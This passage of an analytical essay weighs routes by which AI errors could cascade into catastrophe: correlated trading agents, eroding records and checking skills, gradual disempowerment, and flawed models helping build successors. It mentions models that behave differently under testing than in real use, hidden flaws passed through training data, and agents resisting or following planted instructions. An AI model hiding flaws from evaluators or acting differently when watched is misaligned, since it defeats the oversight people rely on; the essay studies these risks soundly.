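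In *Agents of change*, a speech published on 30 June 2026, Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. If trading agents responded similarly to the same triggers, they could amplify swings in a market already under stress. Breeden suggested considering a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

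In the speech, Breeden ranked cyberattacks ahead of trading as the most immediate concern. AI is finding many software flaws that firms must fix quickly, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit systems that don't yet have it. But a rushed fix can also cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Breeden therefore wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before. One possible remedy is a system that lets one bank take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in 2022.

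International regulators issued similar warnings. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that in June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from many countries, "strongly" encouraged firms' boards to consider safeguards. The FSB has since finalised 12 sound practices for AI adoption, according to its home page. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers, warning of autonomous systems that could exploit cyber weaknesses and transmit disruption across borders, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. In the same letter, he described the global financial system as resilient despite a substantial economic shock, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

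There is little direct evidence on how trading agents would behave in a crisis. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in experimental markets priced an asset close to its underlying value, produced only small bubbles, and varied less in their strategies than human traders. Accurate pricing should make crashes less likely, but if the models all misjudged the same event, similar strategies could make a crash worse because fewer traders would take the other side. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced the launch of a simulation of AI portfolio managers in *Project Logos* (June 2026), but gave no results.

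### Slow loss of records and of the skill to check them

A slower route to catastrophe also has four premises:

1. AI-made records replace or bury the originals.
2. Organisations stop training people who could check the records without AI.
3. Errors build up in many organisations that rely on one another.
4. In a crisis, people can't establish the facts quickly enough to recover.

Hammond and colleagues tested how facts disappear when AI repeatedly rewrites a text. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article several times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite reduced the number of correct answers by about 6%.

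GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and asking for a humorous version makes it more likely to drop details. The score also doesn't distinguish missing facts from false ones. The experiment still shows why the first premise matters, because anyone who had kept the original article could have recovered every lost fact.

The second premise is about people's skills, which can decline before AI is good enough to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Suppose a regulator has 100 people who can check records without AI. Each year ten leave and it trains four replacements, so after ten years it has 40. If the number of records has tripled, each checker has 7.5 times as many to cover. The regulator can hire trainees as soon as it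 notices the problem, but they may need years to become competent.

Kasirzadeh imagines how such losses could end in collapse. In this scenario, by 2040 people can no longer reliably tell synthetic documents from authentic ones, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

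The scenario illustrates the accumulative hypothesis poorly because its trigger is so large. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a society with excellent records and high trust. To support the hypothesis, a scenario needs a shock modest enough that only a weakened society would collapse.

For damage to accumulate, it must also outpace recovery. Suppose each disruption removes 5% of a society's original capacity to cope with shocks. If the society restores 4% before the next one, it has lost 30% after 30 disruptions. If it restores the full 5%, nothing accumulates. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries but expects the capacity for self-correction to shrink over time. She acknowledges that researchers still need to develop and validate models of these feedbacks.

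Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't show that such disruption is irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similarly severe conclusion without assuming any errors. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI replaces most of that work, companies and states will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. Humanity could gradually lose its influence even if every AI system did exactly what its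 operator asked. This gradual disempowerment is not a cascade, but it could remove the people who now detect and stop cascades.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ordinary checks and balances would prevent this. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and supported citizens who no longer had work, those citizens would depend more on the government and have less leverage over it. The loss could also be hard to see, because the economy might be growing quickly.

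The slow route depends most on the assumption that organisations won't rebuild their ability to check once errors start to cost them money. The threat from gradual disempowerment depends more on whether people can keep political power after they lose economic power.

### Models that help build their successors

Developers use AI models to help build and test new ones, which could let a flaw pass from one generation to the next:

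1. A model has a flaw that its developers haven't found.
2. It writes training data, code or tests for its successor, and passes on the flaw.
3. The successor's tests miss the flaw, partly because the earlier model helped write or grade them.
4. Developers and users give later models more power.
5. The flaw then causes harm in many places at once.

Experiments support the second premise by showing that traits can pass through training data that looks harmless. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use models to evaluate the safety of other models, and warn that this could create new feedback loops. They also cite evidence that a model which behaves badly in one setting, such as by writing insecure code, tends to behave badly in unrelated ones.

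The route depends most on the third premise. Suppose each generation's tests have a 30% chance of finding the flaw. If the tests are independent, the flaw has a 17% chance of surviving five generations. If every generation repeats the same tests with the same blind spots, the chance stays at 70%. A single test that doesn't rely on the earlier model could find the flaw and stop it from passing to later generations.

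A flaw must also persist through new training data and ordinary use. A flaw that affects many answers will probably attract complaints, so the most dangerous flaw would appear only in rare situations. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would make such a flaw harder to find. If the final model were powerful enough, the outcome could resemble Kasirzadeh's decisive catastrophe, even though the flaw had spread over several generations of models.

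For all three routes, the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the catastrophic ones:

| Route | Observed | Simulated or tested | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reactions | The 2010 flash crash, and the disruption from a faulty update in 2024 | An altered image spreading among up to a million agents | AI agents causing a lasting collapse of finance or infrastructure |
| Loss of records and skills | Invented references in published papers, and a rising share of AI text online | Facts disappearing over eight rewrites | Institutions losing the ability to establish facts, followed by social collapse |
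| Flawed successors | Models helping to evaluate other models | Traits passing through harmless-looking training data | A hidden flaw surviving several generations and causing widespread harm |

### How much resistance cascades meet

Most cascades run into obstacles. For example, an order exceeds a spending limit, a file has the wrong format, or an employee remembers that the supplier still sells the valve. Organisations that lose money also have a reason to find out why, and can then change their procedures.

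Jedlička makes a similar criticism of whole scenarios, arguing that those from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, such as people organising against AI, governments restricting it, or countries adopting it at different speeds. The criticism is somewhat unfair to both papers, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why checks and balances might fail. But neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and their conclusions depend on it.

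Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the outcome safe. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. Such conflict might slow the spread of AI, but it could also damage the institutions that would have to respond to a cascade.

Better models are another reason for optimism. Models that reason before answering were much less affected by their own earlier mistakes, and newer models have resisted many planted instructions. But if models make a tenth as many errors per action and take 50 times as many actions, the total number of errors rises fivefold. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, because people check less when errors are rare and because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

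The recorded incidents were mostly short. Cline replaced its unauthorised update after about eight hours, and PyPI removed the malicious package after about one. This is evidence that existing defences work, but the record is selective. Investigators usually write about a cascade after somebody has found and stopped it, so errors that are still spreading unnoticed don't appear. Companies also rarely publish the many small errors that employees catch immediately, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The published cases therefore can't show what share of cascades people contain.

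A person had to end the AI Village agents' search for a nonexistent list, and people noticed most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant system. If companies remove such people because a system seems reliable, its past record becomes a poor guide to its future safety. The record also becomes a poor guide if the system gets faster, since an employee who could stop a cascade within a day may not be able to stop one that lasts a minute.

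Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act before they have settled these questions. If the harm from a cascade doubles every week, waiting four weeks makes it 16 times as large, while the burden of early precautions usually grows much more slowly. This is a good argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as a trading halt that takes effect only after an extreme price movement. It is a weaker argument for requiring human approval of every agent action, which would slow all ordinary work to prevent a rare disaster and which Breeden considers unrealistic.
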